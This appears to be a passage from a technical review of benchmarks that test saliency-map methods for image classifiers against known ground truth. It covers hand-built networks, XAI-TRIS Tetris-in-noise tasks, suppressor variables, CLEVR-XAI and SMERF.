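Agreement is worse with the fault in both sets of numbers. But according to the appendix, the reference ranking is based on positive pixels in one case and on all coloured pixels in the other, so the fault may not explain the whole difference. Deletion put the eight methods in the same order both times, so the change in its agreement must come entirely from the reference ranking.

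### Negative evidence, unused copies and missing patterns

Counting treats every pixel of a colour alike, which makes the correct map simple but leaves out much of what classifiers do. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built a convolutional network from the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. Each image is a 3 × 3 grid of cells that can hold small patterns, which they call concepts. The early layers detect a pattern wherever it occurs, and the later layers check its position. One class requires a pattern in a particular cell, another requires it in exactly one of two cells, and a third requires it to be absent from four cells.

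To find the correct map, Brandt and colleagues traced influence backwards from the class. AND and NOT pass full influence to each input, while OR divides it among the inputs that are on. At the lowest level, they multiplied the influence by the pattern detector's weights and, for a pattern that supports the class, also by the pixel values.

They tested 14 methods and found four kinds of failure, one of which concerned negative contributions. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad both scored 0.70 on a measure of precision for pixels that supported the class, but only 0.44 and 0.47 for pixels that counted against it. Both methods marked many pixels as negative evidence that were not. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on the negative measure because it never marks anything as negative. Its score for finding the negative pixels was 0.19.

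Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ also highlighted unused copies of a pattern. If a copy in the top left cell decides the class and another sits in the bottom right, the maps highlight both, even though the later layers don't use the second. This happens because these methods give each feature map a single weight for all positions, so the failure should appear in any network whose final layers use position. It matters less in a network like ResNet-50, which averages each feature map before its final step, so every copy contributes.

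The methods also had difficulty with non-linear relations. One class requires a pattern in exactly one of two cells, A and B. When the pattern is only in A, Brandt and colleagues argue that a correct map should mark both cells, because a pattern in B would have changed the answer. Only LIME, KernelSHAP and DeconvNet, an older relative of guided backpropagation, marked B even partly. DeconvNet captured only part of B's role. The network computes "A or B, and not both", and DeconvNet reflects how B would help satisfy "A or B" but drops the negative gradient through which B would violate "not both".

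The fourth failure was that none of the 14 methods gave a fully correct map when an image belonged to a class because a pattern was missing. A unit that detects a missing pattern is inactive, and most of the gradient methods don't propagate through inactive units. This part of the ground truth is more open to dispute, since many methods are meant to divide credit among the features that are present. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of ground truth may conflict with what a method is designed to highlight.

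A later version of the work, by Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) in *BEAM*, came out at a conference in August 2026. It reports the same four failures and adds a hand-built vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence all the others.

The overall ranking from 2023 deserves less confidence than the four failures. On a score that took signs into account, integrated gradients got 0.94 and gradient times input 0.90, ahead of SmoothGrad at 0.67, guided backpropagation at 0.63, Grad-CAM at 0.46 and LIME at 0.41. But the ground truth for a supporting pattern is a weight multiplied by a pixel value, which is close to what the two top-scoring methods calculate. Brandt and colleagues also note that the darkening used by integrated gradients is ideally suited to classes that need a pattern to be present.

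Their results also show that perturbation scores can miss inaccurate maps. The deletion scores of all 14 methods lay between 0.13 and 0.18, and RISE tied for the best, yet its rank accuracy against the ground truth was 0.20, the lowest of all. RISE's maps looked shifted or biased for a reason that Brandt and colleagues could not identify.

### Circles against squares

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) wrote a rule by hand but had a network learn it. Their 65 by 65 pixel images contain circular and square frames of random size and position, and the network decides which kind covers more area. Compared with a blank image, every circle pixel counts towards the answer "circles" and every square pixel counts against that answer.

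The network was trained on 450,000 images, which the paper calls an unrealistically high number, so that it would learn the rule almost perfectly. It correctly classified just over 99% of 50,000 new images. However, a network could estimate a shape's area from its outline, in which case the inner pixels would matter less than the ground truth assumes.

The most accurate method was a composite version of LRP, which uses the basic rule in the last layers and a rule based only on positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Its maps had a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 with the ground truth. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepSHAP reached 0.5 to 0.6. Their maps had mostly correct signs but some noise.

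LRP with the positive-only rule in every layer scored only 0.1 to 0.2. It highlighted all the frames but gave them all the same sign. This rule multiplies relevance by positive fractions at each layer, so every pixel gets the same sign as the output. These scores come from a few example images, but Mamalakis and colleagues report that the same two versions of LRP came first and last across many samples.

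They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer to compensate, so the network's outputs stayed the same. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and most versions of LRP, including the composite method that had scored highest, gave no credit to the bodies of the frames, and most of them highlighted only the perimeters. These methods give no credit to a pixel stored as 0, as with the black ball under a black baseline. Integrated gradients would have given its original map if the baseline had also moved to −1. Plain gradients and DeepSHAP were unaffected. The composite method's high score therefore depended on storing empty pixels as 0.

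### When either feature is enough

Suppose a classifier answers "bird" if it finds a beak or a wing, and a picture shows both. Let a and b be 1 if the beak and the wing are present and 0 if they are not. A small network can compute the rule as

f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if an image contains a beak, a wing or both, and 0 if it contains neither. Write this rule as f(beak, wing), where each input is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. In an image with both features, occluding the beak lowers the output by f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the beak gets a score of zero. The wing does too, for the same reason. The saliency map is therefore empty, even though the output depends only on these two features.

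Shapley values instead give each feature one half, the average over the two orders in which the features can be added. If the beak is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and the wing adds nothing. If the wing is added first, it gets all the credit. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) also gives each feature one half, because the output rises over the first half of the path and then stays flat. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is zero. If importance means how much of the output a feature can produce alone, each feature deserves full credit.

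All of these answers are calculated correctly. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature while the other stays, and the Shapley value divides the total effect of having both features between them. Someone who knows the full rule still has to decide which quantity the map should show.

Knowing the weights doesn't always help. The network

g(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

gives the same output as f for all four combinations of beak and wing. With both present, however, the unit that handles the wing is off, and integrated gradients gives all the credit to the beak (with the usual software convention that the gradient of a ReLU at zero is zero). The Shapley values are still one half each, because they depend only on the outputs. So two classifiers that follow the same rule can have different correct maps if "used" refers to the internal calculation, and the same correct map if it refers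 to the answers.

Researchers who build benchmarks have dealt with this case in several ways.

| Source of the ground truth | Credit when both features are present |
|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues | Half each |
| *XAI-Units* | Half each |
| *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* | Either one is enough, or both, depending on the measure |
| *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* | Zero each |

AttributionLab avoids the problem because every pixel in its colour task adds to a count and none can replace another. Brandt and colleagues split the credit but left out images in which a pattern defined by an OR has to be absent, because they considered the correct map for these images ambiguous.

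*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour, like unit tests in software. Most take a short list of numbers instead of an image. For an OR, the ground truth divides the credit equally among the inputs that would have to change to reverse the answer. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.000 on this test, sampled Shapley values 0.010, LIME about 0.06 and KernelSHAP 0.352. Lee and colleagues offer no ground truth for longer logical formulas because they found it difficult to define a suitable baseline.

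The benchmark's treatment of conflicting features affects the scores. Suppose one feature adds 5 to the output and another cancels it, leaving 0. (This differs from a suppressor, which cancels noise.) The benchmark always introduces the contributing feature first, so the correct values are 5 and −5. Exact Shapley values average over both orders, giving 2.5 and −2.5, which are scored as wrong. Sampled Shapley values had an error of 0.055 on the hand-built networks, the lowest of any method, and some of that error may come only from this difference in definition.

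Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, apply a more permissive test to 14 methods, using 21 logical datasets made of short sequences. When an OR is true, they distinguish the minimal set of inputs that fixes the answer, which is any one true input, from the maximal set, which is all the true inputs. Each dataset except the smallest type also contains irrelevant inputs, and a needed input should score higher than any of those. The test doesn't require exact values, so if an OR has two true inputs, a map can pass by giving each of them either half or full credit.

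Schwenke and Atzmueller based their main results on trained networks that reached 100% accuracy. Even the best method on this measure, integrated gradients, ranked some needed information below an irrelevant input in 26% of cases, averaged over classes. Grad-CAM did so in 46% and the worst method in 53%. Rules of the "exactly one" type were generally the hardest. No method captured all the needed information consistently in any scenario.

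Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define importance as the change in a trained network's output when they remove one part of the input. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output, both get zero importance. This ground truth also applies to inaccurate networks, because it comes from their actual outputs. On silhouettes of computer-generated birds, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline back through the network) had the highest SIM, at just 0.38. LIME had the lowest SIM, 0.29, but the highest score for separating relevant from irrelevant areas, 0.93 against a chance level of 0.5.

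The definition matters even more in the researchers' test on tables of numbers, where they lower one input by a hundredth of its range and record how the output changes. Plain gradients had a SIM of 0.98, far above the 0.78 of the next method. They were bound to do well, because a gradient is the rate of change for a tiny step. The result is little evidence of whether gradients would match a ground truth based on removing a feature entirely.

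### Whether the failures apply to trained networks

The obvious objection to hand-built networks is that nobody uses them. The AttributionLab colour detector responds to one exact colour and ignores a shade one level away, while a trained network usually responds to a range of similar colours. Zhang, Li and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, although a model from their second task has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. Brandt and colleagues say they gave up realism to obtain a ground truth.

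*AttributionLab* replies that designers usually present saliency methods as suitable for any network of a certain type. A single failure on such a network refutes that claim, though a success doesn't show that the method works on other networks. The logic is sound, but it sets a standard that many users don't need. Someone who applies Grad-CAM to a photograph classifier wants it to work on that classifier, and may not mind if it fails on an artificial one.

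Lee and colleagues answer that only a hand-built network can guarantee that the classifier follows the intended rule. They also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, which allows a direct comparison. For conflicting features, the average errors were:

| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 |
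| LIME (lasso version) | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did much worse than LIME on the hand-built network but better on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built network concentrates the conflict in a few units, whose gradients drop to zero, while training spreads it over many units. If so, the hand-built test exaggerates a real weakness. The comparison is less reliable, however, because the trained networks had learned the rule imperfectly, so the ground truth was only approximately right for them.

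Their image tests use only trained networks. When backgrounds gave no clue to the label, three methods placed about 95% of their relevance on or just around the object for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer draws on more distant parts of the image. The methods could also be less accurate on transformers, and without a hand-built network, researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from these scores.

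When a saliency map for a hand-built network disagrees with the ground truth, the cause must be the method, its software or the definition of the ground truth. This helped Lee and colleagues find a fault in Captum, a popular software package for saliency methods. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a task where several other methods had none. The package applied a normalisation step at the wrong point, and the error fell to zero when the researchers followed the procedure in the original DeepLIFT paper.

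How far a failure applies to other networks depends on its cause. Some failures follow from the method's formula. The positive-only version of LRP can't mix positive and negative scores in any network with the usual ReLU units, and gradient times input assigns zero to any pixel stored as zero, whatever the network. The large effect of a black baseline in AttributionLab is less certain to recur at the same strength, because it depends on random channels that the researchers added.

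## Tests with a known signal hidden in noise

Researchers know exactly what rule a hand-built network follows, but few people will ever need to explain such a network. They can instead train an ordinary network on images they control. They hide a label-dependent pattern in random noise, so they know exactly which pixels carry information about the label. They don't control how the network uses those pixels or whether it also uses others.

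### The XAI-TRIS tasks

*XAI-TRIS*, which Clark, Wilming and Haufe introduced in 2023, takes its patterns from the game Tetris. Each image is a grid of 64 × 64 grey pixels that contains a T-shaped piece, an L-shaped piece or both, and a network has to sort the images into two classes. In three of the four tasks, the image is a weighted sum,

image = α × shape + (1 − α) × noise,

where α sets the strength of the signal. The tasks are:

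- **Linear.** One class has a T near the top left corner and the other has an L near the bottom right. A weighted sum of the pixels is enough to separate them.
- **Multiplicative.** The positions are the same, but the image is (1 − α × shape) × noise. The shape changes how much the noise varies and leaves the average brightness alone, so a weighted sum no longer works.
- **Rigid.** Each image has one thinner piece, which can be anywhere and can face in any of four directions.
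- **XOR.** Both pieces are in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. One class has two bright or two dark pieces, and the other has one of each.

The mask covers the pixels of the pieces. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, it covers both positions in every image, because a missing T is as informative as an L.

The background also varies among three types. White noise gives every pixel an independent random value. Correlated noise is strongly blurred white noise, so neighbouring pixels have similar values. The third type is a greyscale photograph from ImageNet, a large public image collection.

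The benchmark has three kinds of classifier: a linear one, a perceptron with four fully connected layers, and a convolutional network with four convolutional layers. The researchers chose α for each task and background so that the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy. (The linear classifier could do this only on the linear task.) For the convolutional network, the signal strengths and accuracies were:

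| Task | White noise | Correlated noise | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | α = 0.03, 90.1% | α = 0.02, 99.9% | α = 0.1, 93.9% |
| Multiplicative | α = 0.64, 100.0% | α = 0.04, 98.5% | α = 0.3, 91.3% |
| Rigid | α = 0.575, 100.0% | α = 0.375, 100.0% | α = 0.6, 99.9% |
| XOR | α = 0.1, 100.0% | α = 0.1, 100.0% | α = 0.2, 100.0% |

They then ran 16 saliency methods, mostly with default settings, on images that the classifiers got right. The trivial controls were random noise, two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace) and the image itself used as a map.

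One of the two scores is precision, which is the same as rank accuracy. The other is 1 − EMD/D, where EMD is the earth mover's distance and D is the longest distance between two pixels. A useless map gets well above zero on the second score. For example, if a map spreads relevance evenly over a square image with a small shape in the centre, the relevance has to move 0.38 image widths on average to reach the shape. The diagonal is 1.41 widths, so the map scores 0.73. If the shape were in a corner, the map would score 0.46.

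### How the methods compared with the controls

In the XAI-TRIS plots, how the methods compare with the controls depends on the score. The Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods on earth mover's distance in the rigid and XOR tasks with correlated noise. Most methods beat the controls on precision for most combinations of task and classifier, although in a smaller 8 × 8 version they were generally close to the controls on the convolutional network. The abstract's claim that popular methods are often unable to significantly outperform random baselines and edge detectors fits the earth mover's distance results better than the precision results.

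An edge map marks the outline of a piece and misses some of its interior. This hurts a distance-based score only a little, because the missing pixels are right beside the outline, but it hurts precision more. The rigid task with correlated noise also suits an edge filter unusually well, because the piece has the only sharp edges in the picture.

The filters lose this advantage when the target is diffuse. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* also includes tests on brain scans with blurry artificial lesions. The earth mover's distance, as a fraction of the maximum possible, was 0.101 for integrated gradients, 0.131 for Laplace and 0.137 for Sobel (lower is better). But even for integrated gradients, 89% of the relevance lay outside the lesions.

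More recent numbers come from Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, who reran the benchmark on 8 × 8 images with a tiny convolutional network of 234 parameters. With white noise, the average IoU scores were:

| Map | Linear | Multiplicative | Rigid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 |
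| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.098 |
| Average squared gradient over the training set | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 |

Integrated gradients had by far the best map on the rigid task but did worse than random on the multiplicative one. Katakam attributes the poor result to noisy gradients along the integration path. A simpler reason may be that multiplying by (1 − α × shape) pushes the piece's pixels towards zero, which is also the baseline, so the method assigns them little importance.

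The masks may also have contributed. Katakam's masks cover only the four pixels of the piece that is present, whereas XAI-TRIS would also count the place where the other piece is missing. A map that correctly marked both places could get an IoU of only 0.5. This difference doesn't affect the rigid task, which has only one place to mark.

The last row of the table shows that a map can score well on a task with fixed positions without explaining why the network classified a particular image as it did. The map in that row is identical for every image, but it had the best score on the multiplicative task because the pieces never move. On the rigid task, it was barely better than random.

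Katakam's rerun left out the comparison with edge filters. Its XOR results are best ignored because they include negative IoU scores, and an overlap between two regions can't be negative. With correlated noise, its networks were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the 8 × 8 convolutional networks in *XAI-TRIS* were right at least 86% of the time.

### Different maps for different classifiers

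XAI-TRIS also found that classifiers that solved the same task could have very different maps, which marked different parts of the pieces and wrongly marked different background pixels. When the background was a photograph, the perceptron's maps tended to highlight it, even though the perceptron's accuracy on those tasks was 86% or higher. The convolutional network had better maps than the perceptron on the rigid task, and the linear classifier's maps matched the mask best.

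The researchers worry that people will misread such maps or lose trust in the classifiers. But the differences are not necessarily errors in the saliency maps. A perceptron has separate weights for every position, so it has to learn what a T looks like in each place, and it may depend more on the background than a convolutional network does. Comparing its map with the mask can't show whether it does, because the mask is the same for every classifier.

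Some failures come from the saliency methods themselves. LIME's maps made little sense for any of the classifiers at 64 × 64 pixels but were better at 8 × 8, which suggests that its default settings were unsuited to 4,096 separate pixels.

The linear classifier is the only model for which we know which pixels it uses, because its gradient map shows the size of its weights. If the map highlights a pixel outside the mask, the classifier does use that pixel, which can improve its accuracy when the noise is correlated across pixels.

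### A pixel that helps without carrying information

Suppose the label s is either 1 or −1, and an image has two pixels:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d,

where d is random noise. In one image, s = 1 and d = 3, so the pixels are 4 and 3. In another, s = −1 and d = 5, so the pixels are 4 and 5. Nobody could tell these images apart from x₁, which is 4 in both. But x₁ − x₂ is 1 for one image and −1 for the other, and it gives the right label every time. The best classifier therefore needs x₂, although x₂ on its own says nothing about the label. This makes x₂ a suppressor.

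The common methods all highlight x₂. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the two pixels look equally important. For the image with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a baseline of zero all give 4 to x₁ and −3 to x₂.

The noise in the two pixels doesn't have to be identical. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, analyse a case where the noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The weights of the best linear classifier then satisfy

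w₂ / w₁ = −c σ₁ / σ₂,

so the suppressor gets some weight unless the correlation is exactly zero.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) built an image version of this. Two blobs on the left of an 8 × 8 image carry the signal, and two blobs along the top carry a distracting pattern unrelated to the label. The two patterns overlap in the top left corner, so a classifier can use the top right blob to remove the distracting pattern from the top left one. Many popular explanation methods produced maps that matched a mask of the signal blobs poorly.

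Blurred noise creates suppressors all over an image, because a background pixel beside a Tetris piece has nearly the same noise as the pixels in the piece. Classifiers in XAI-TRIS seem to benefit from this. The linear classifier was 89.7% accurate with white noise at α = 0.03, but 100.0% accurate with correlated noise and a weaker signal (α = 0.02). The natural way to achieve this is to subtract the surrounding pixels from those in the piece. The Laplace filter does much the same by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. But it records the result at that pixel, whereas a saliency map may also mark the neighbours that the classifier subtracted.

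In most cases the saliency methods scored worse with correlated noise than with white noise, and XAI-TRIS attributes this to suppressors. But α changed along with the noise in every task except XOR, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* ran a better-controlled test, which fixed α at 0.2 in the XOR task and gradually replaced white noise with correlated noise. Every method got worse except PatternLocal, the paper's own method, which aims to remove suppressors from maps.

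The whitening experiments support the same conclusion. Whitening transforms pixels so that they are no longer correlated. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues tried five versions of whitening on the correlated images, retraining the classifiers each time. Three versions brought the average scores almost back to the white-noise level, though the gains varied a lot between saliency methods and classifiers.

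It is less clear that whitening makes a map more truthful, because each whitened pixel is a mixture of the original ones. In the two-pixel example, whitening could subtract some of x₂ from x₁ before the classifier receives either. The whole system would still depend on x₂, but the saliency map wouldn't show the dependence that occurs in the preprocessing.

### Whether highlighting a suppressor is a mistake

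XAI-TRIS treats a feature as important only if the feature has a statistical association with the label, "or is associated to it by construction". Wilming and colleagues had already defined importance as statistical dependence between a feature and the label.

The argument for this definition is based on how people use saliency maps. For example, a classifier might predict epilepsy from seizure activity in one part of the brain and use a sensor over a healthy part to cancel noise. A map that highlights both parts could lead a doctor to conclude that the healthy one is diseased. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, add that suppressors often won't match what an expert expects, so an expert might reject a sound classifier. They also note that changing a suppressor may not affect the real-world outcome, even if it changes the classifier's output. And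 someone looking for confounders (outside factors that influence both the inputs and the outcome) needs to know which features are associated with the outcome.

The rival definition takes the ground truth from the classifier. AttributionLab does this by specifying the classifier's rule, while Lee and colleagues calculate the correct values by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero. For the classifier x₁ − x₂ and the image with pixels 4 and 3, replacing x₂ with zero gives it a value of −3, so a map that left x₂ blank would be wrong.

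This definition is better for anyone who needs to know how the classifier will behave. If the sensor over the healthy part of the brain breaks and always reads zero, the image with pixels 4 and 5 becomes 4 and 0, and the output changes from −1 to 4. An engineer relying on a map of statistical associations would have thought that sensor was safe to remove. The definition is also better for an attacker who can alter only the background, or an auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses a feature at all.

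A doctor looking for diseased tissue, or a scientist using a trained network to learn about the world, needs the statistical definition. For finding shortcuts, the two definitions usually agree. The snow in the wolf photographs predicted the label and the classifier used it, so a map must highlight it under either definition. When a map highlights something unexpected, it could be a shortcut or a harmless suppressor. Checking whether the feature predicts the label in the data can often distinguish them, and doesn't require a saliency method.

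Both that check and the statistical definition have limits. In the XOR task, the T is bright half the time in both classes, so its pixels don't predict the label on their own. They become informative only in combination with the L, but x₂ also becomes informative in combination with x₁. The difference is that the researchers put the signal in the T and not in x₂, which is presumably why XAI-TRIS includes the words "by construction". Nobody has that knowledge about real photographs, so the same distinction can't be made there.

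The same difficulty appears in the example used to introduce PatternLocal. There are two signals, s₁ and s₂, and the inputs are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d.

The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). None of the three inputs predicts the label on its own, but only x₃ counts as the suppressor. If s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 1, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so x₃ looks as important as x₁.

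PatternLocal instead gives values in the ratio 1:2:0. It approximates the classifier locally with a linear function, then measures how each input varies with that function's output across similar training images. In the simpler example, the output x₁ − x₂ equals s, which does not vary with x₂, so x₂ gets zero.

This works if the classifier has cancelled the noise properly. Suppose a poor classifier uses only x₁. Its output and x₂ both contain d, so they vary together. If the signal and the noise each have variance 1, the method gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0.5. The value for x₂ is an error under either definition, because x₂ contains no information about the label and the classifier doesn't use it. A map meant to show what matters in the data can thus depend on how good the classifier is.

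A low score on XAI-TRIS with correlated noise is thus weak evidence that a method misreports its classifier, since the classifier probably uses pixels outside the mask. It is good evidence, though, that users will sometimes be wrong if they treat the highlighted pixels as signs of the label. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) themselves acknowledge in *EXACT* that classifiers in such tests also use suppressors in practice, although ideally they would learn only the patterns in the mask.

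### EXACT, a common platform for submissions

Their paper proposed a website that would run tests like these the same way for everyone. Each dataset is called a "challenge". A researcher downloads the training images and an already trained classifier, puts the code for a saliency method into a template, and submits it. The website runs the code on private test images, calculates precision, earth mover's distance and mass accuracy, and adds the results to a public leaderboard.

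Besides XAI-TRIS, the plan included the picture with two overlapping pairs of blobs and the brain scans with artificial lesions. At the time, the team had tested the prototype only on XAI-TRIS. Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, was to host the public version.

There is little sign that anyone outside the project has used EXACT since. The code is public, but braindatalab's page for the software, also called *evalXai*, lists no releases, and its instructions are for running the platform on one's own computer. There seems to be no public leaderboard, nor any paper that used EXACT to score a new method.

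Researchers have kept using XAI-TRIS, but in different ways. The PatternLocal experiments tuned some methods' settings on validation images and required classifiers to reach 90% accuracy, whereas the original benchmark mostly used default settings and required 80%. Katakam used smaller masks and a different set of scores. Katakam's correlated-noise networks never learned the task, a problem that EXACT's shared classifiers would have prevented.

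## Tests with computer-generated scenes and objects

A Tetris piece hidden in noise has an exact mask but looks nothing like a photograph. Computer-generated scenes look more like photographs. Rendering software draws a picture from a description that lists every object's shape, colour and position, along with the lighting and the viewpoint. The picture can have shadows and objects that partly hide each other, and researchers still know which object each pixel belongs to. They can also delete one object from the description and render the scene again. The software then draws whatever was behind the object instead of leaving a grey patch.

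### Questions about a scene

Arras and colleagues based CLEVR-XAI on CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes for testing whether networks can answer questions about pictures. Each of their 10,000 scenes has 3 to 10 simple solids, such as cubes and cylinders, on a plain grey surface. They made the masks by rendering each scene again with the lights off and a different colour for each object.

The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and chooses one of 28 answers. The correct map depends on which objects matter to the question, so one picture has different correct maps for different questions. An edge map or a central blob would be the same for every question. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions, each about one property of one object, and 100,000 complex ones.

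The network is of a type called a Relation Network. Four convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of features, and a separate part turns the question into a list of numbers. The network then processes every pair of grid cells together with the question and adds up the results to choose an answer. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. For those correct answers, the average scores of most of the methods were:

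| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
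| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels on average, so the chance level is about 0.03. A map that marked all the objects evenly, regardless of the question, would have a mass accuracy of about 0.16. DeconvNet scored barely higher than this, and Grad-CAM scored lower.

Grad-CAM's failure has a lot to do with this network. The question enters the calculation only after the last convolutional layer, so the feature maps are identical for every question about a scene. Grad-CAM gives each feature map only one weight, so it can't single out the position that the question is about. The four layers also leave a coarse grid of 7 × 7 cells, each about 18 pixels wide, while a typical small object is about 14 pixels wide. Both problems would be less serious for a classifier of photographs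 that each show one large object.

Wojciech Samek, one of the three authors, had helped develop LRP. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where he works, quoted him as "extremely happy" that the method was among the best. His stake matters because the team tuned every method on the benchmark itself, and the settings made a large difference. Integrated gradients would have scored only 0.27 on both measures with a black baseline, but did much better when the baseline was the average colour of the training images. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy with the settings its inventors recommended. LRP also did very poorly when it used only the basic rule with a small constant added for stability.

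Excitation backpropagation provides some reassurance because it came second with almost nothing to tune. It is the same as LRP with the positive-only rule in every layer. This version of LRP came last in the test with circles and squares, where signs mattered, but CLEVR-XAI's masks have no signs and the scoring converts every map to positive values.

Integrated gradients placed 97% of its relevance on objects, so nearly all the relevance that missed the target was on other objects. Some of that relevance may be correctly placed, because to find the tiny cyan sphere, the network has to tell it apart from everything else in the scene, and a Relation Network compares every pair of positions. Arras and colleagues checked their masks by repeating the test with only colour questions, since an object's colour can be found only on the object itself. The best methods' scores hardly changed, with LRP's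 mass accuracy rising to 0.87 and integrated gradients' falling to 0.70. This is good evidence that the network relies on the target for other questions too, but it doesn't rule out that the network also uses other objects to find the target. The masks also leave out shadows, which could help the network answer questions about shape.

The scores include only correct answers, because when the network answers wrongly, a low score may not mean that the map is wrong. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and every method had a mass accuracy of 0.0 on the ball. The maps suggested that the network had used a small brown cylinder instead, in which case they correctly excluded the ball.

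Complex questions can involve several objects, so it is less clear which ones belong in the mask. One such question is about a small brown sphere among the shiny objects, and other objects of its size. The narrowest mask covers only the sphere, a wider one adds the other small objects, and the widest adds all the shiny ones. Across the complex questions that didn't involve counting, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82, 0.84 and 0.91 for these three kinds of mask, though wider masks also score higher by chance. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same.

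### Rules of increasing complexity

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, used much plainer images to study what happens when a network's answer depends on several objects. Each image in their benchmark, SMERF, is 64 by 64 pixels with a black background, and may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box in random positions. This allows 12 combinations of objects.

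They trained networks on seven rules. Two are simple. In one, the answer is 1 if the large box is present. In the other, it is 1 if the letter is B and 0 if it is A. A third requires both boxes. The other four are conditional. In one, if the large box is present, the answer is 1 only if the small box is there too. If the large box is absent, the answer depends on the letter.

Kim and colleagues then tested each network separately on every combination of objects for which its rule gives an answer. Accuracy was 100% on every combination for the simple rules and at least 90% on each for the others. This is much stronger evidence than high overall accuracy, because many combinations differ in only one object, so a network that ignored the small box when it mattered would fail on some of them.

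The main score is mass accuracy, calculated separately for relevant and irrelevant objects. A method succeeds on a combination if more than half of its relevance is on the relevant objects. With the simple rules, most of the ten methods averaged above one half, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet did not. Even the better methods moved some relevance to irrelevant objects whenever these were present. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method to succeed on every combination for both simple rules.

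Every method scored lower on the more complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT averaged barely above one half, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP dropped further. No method succeeded on every combination for any complex rule, except one version of LRP on the rule that requires both boxes. Every method's average IoU was below 0.5.

The conditional rule described above shows a clear failure of most methods and a weakness in the ground truth. Suppose an image contains the large box and a B but no small box, so the answer is 0. Removing the B does not change the answer, while removing the large box changes it to 1, so a correct map should highlight the box. Counting different versions separately, 13 of 15 methods had their lowest score on this combination, and most of them put more relevance on the letter. However, the network may detect the B and then cancel its effect, and a method that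 follows this internal calculation might be right to mark the letter.

If an A replaces the B, the answer is still 0, but it now stays 0 when either the letter or the box is removed. Either one alone is enough, as with the beak and the wing, yet SMERF's ground truth marks only the box. That choice follows from how the researchers stated the rule, since the network's answers don't determine whether the ground truth should mark the box, the letter or both.

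Maps for different rules looked alike, which is the most worrying result for users. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods in the test, highlighted essentially every object regardless of the rule. In some images, the large box appeared most important even for networks whose rule ignored it. Someone who didn't already know the rule could not have worked it out from these maps.

Kim and colleagues used a larger network and more training images for most of the complex rules, which could have caused the drop in scores. But they found the same pattern with two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16. Training networks to resist deliberately misleading changes to their input improved the scores of plain gradients and SmoothGrad on the simple rules, but scores still fell sharply on the complex ones.

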